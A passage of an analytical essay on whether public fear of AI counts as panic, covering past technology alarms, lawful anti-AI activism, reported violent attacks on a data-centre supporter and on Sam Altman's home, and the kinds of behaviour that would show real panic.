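Orben's account helps explain why alarm about a technology can fade without anyone showing that it was wrong. It is also a reason not to assume that a doctor or scientist who raises an alarm must be right. But she mostly writes about the effects of media on young people, so her examples provide little evidence about whether engineers could lose control of a superintelligence.

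Some past alarms were also justified. In 1925 American public-health experts warned that leaded petrol could slowly poison the population, yet the United States did not fully ban it for road vehicles until 1996. People who list technology panics tend to leave out cases like this, because a fear that came true no longer looks like a panic. Even if nine in ten earlier alarms had been false, a person who knew nothing else about AI might give this one a 10 per cent chance of being right, which would be very high for a risk of extinction.

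### What alarmed people have done

Most people who have acted on their alarm have acted lawfully. By the end of 2025, hundreds of local groups in 42 American states were opposing data centres, according to a report cited by The Soufan Center (2026). Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* reports that PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after the Hugging Face attack and reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning, when the group organised protests in Paris, London and Berlin.

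Pull the Plug, a British group with about 300 members, disrupts industry events. In autumn 2026 its activists unfurled a banner and shouted during a London dinner where an Nvidia executive was speaking. One of them, a bartender who had never done anything like it, said she wanted to show others that they "don't have to feel powerless".

A few people have made threats or used violence. In November 2025 OpenAI reportedly told staff in San Francisco to stay indoors after an alleged threat from a man formerly associated with Stop AI, a group that has blockaded OpenAI's offices. Early on 6 April 2026, somebody fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor, while he and his eight-year-old son slept. The attacker left a note reading "No Data Centers". Five days earlier a city commission had cleared the way for a $500 million data centre that Gibson supported. Police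 had made no arrest by late October, according to Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026).

Four days after the Indianapolis shooting, someone attacked the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. FBI agent Villalobos (2026) alleges in *Criminal Complaint* that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a lit petrol bomb that set fire to a driveway gate. He then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters with kerosene, hit the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt. According to the complaint, he was carrying a document that advocated killing AI executives, listed names and addresses, and discussed "our impending extinction". He has pleaded not guilty to state and federal charges, including attempted murder.

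An FBI official called the attack "planned, targeted" (OPB, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*, 2026), but the suspect's lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). Both could be true, since a psychotic person can make plans and his delusions may draw on what he has been reading.

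The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) reports that the attacker had joined PauseAI's public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. One of them read, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." A moderator replied by threatening to ban him if he called for violence. PauseAI condemned the attack and said he had no other involvement with the group. It also argued that more people might act alone if they had no peaceful outlets for their fears. The Zambian Observer's *A flaming Molotov cocktail hits OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home* reports that Stop AI also condemned the violence. The attacker may already have been frightened when he joined PauseAI's server, so his messages don't show that the forum made him more extreme.

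Other incidents are harder to connect with fear of AI. Two days after the petrol bomb, someone in a passing car appeared to fire a shot at Altman's property. Police arrested two people for negligent discharge of a firearm, but Thubron's *Man who vandalized Sam Altman's home claimed AI would end humanity* gives no motive. The *Wall Street Journal* report *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) describes a man who had applied for a job at Anthropic and allegedly threatened employees' children as "punishment" for a supposed theft. His motive sounds more like a personal grievance than a fear of superintelligence.

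### Why a few attacks are poor evidence of panic

Exame reports that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, classes the attacks on Gibson's and Altman's homes as terrorism but found no link between them and no organisation behind them. If about 140 million American adults are more concerned than excited about AI, two attacks amount to one for every 70 million of those adults. A third attack would raise that rate by half even if the public mood stayed the same. A planned attack is also close to the opposite of panic, because the attacker approaches what he fears instead of fleeing it.

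Fear of technology may make people more tolerant of violence. GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026) cites a study that found a "robust association" between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. But feeling betrayed by society might lead people both to fear technology and to support violence. And someone who supports violence in a survey will very probably never commit any.

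Promotion of AI, as well as campaigners' warnings, may drive people to desperation. Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, reports the view that describing AI as both inevitable and disruptive can have this effect. If so, a company may contribute to the problem when it boasts that its product will replace millions of workers whether they like it or not.

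Even rare attacks matter, because someone could have died and because they can change how everyone else behaves. Ellis and colleagues found that executives were reconsidering how they talk about their products, which could lead to more careful claims or to silence about real dangers. Police may start to treat peaceful critics as suspects. WIRED's *US law enforcement warns of "anti-tech extremism" as AI hatred grows* describes police intelligence warnings of this kind and argues that the Trump administration has already turned domestic surveillance against lawful speech and assembly. Officials who respond to a few attackers by watching thousands of protesters would make the mistake that Clarke and Chess describe.

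### What panic about AI would look like

To show that people had panicked about AI, researchers would need evidence of how those people behaved. People might flee a town because of a rumour about a rogue AI, empty the shops after a false report, or refuse urgent treatment because a hospital uses AI. A carefully considered decision would not count as panic, even if it involved a sacrifice. For example, thezvi reports that Robert O'Callahan, an engineer, gave up work he enjoyed at Google because his team was designing chips to speed up AI, which he thought was already advancing too fast.

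Panic is more likely after a sudden accident than after another warning about extinction. Suppose a rumour spread that AI agents had broken into a large bank. The threat would be immediate, customers could still protect themselves by withdrawing their money, and each might fear that others would get there first. Alan Greenspan, then head of the US Federal Reserve, worried about a similar rush to withdraw money before 2000, when people expected computers to fail, but it never came. Even then, it would be hard to say whether a bank run was panic, since joining one can be sensible once others have started.

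There seems to be no record of mass flight, hoarding or bank runs over AI, even after the attack on Hugging Face. Smaller episodes could have gone unnoticed, because pollsters have mostly asked people how they feel about AI rather than what they have done about it. After the next serious incident, researchers could ask a random sample of people what they heard, whether they believed it and what they did next, as Rosengren's team did in Sweden.
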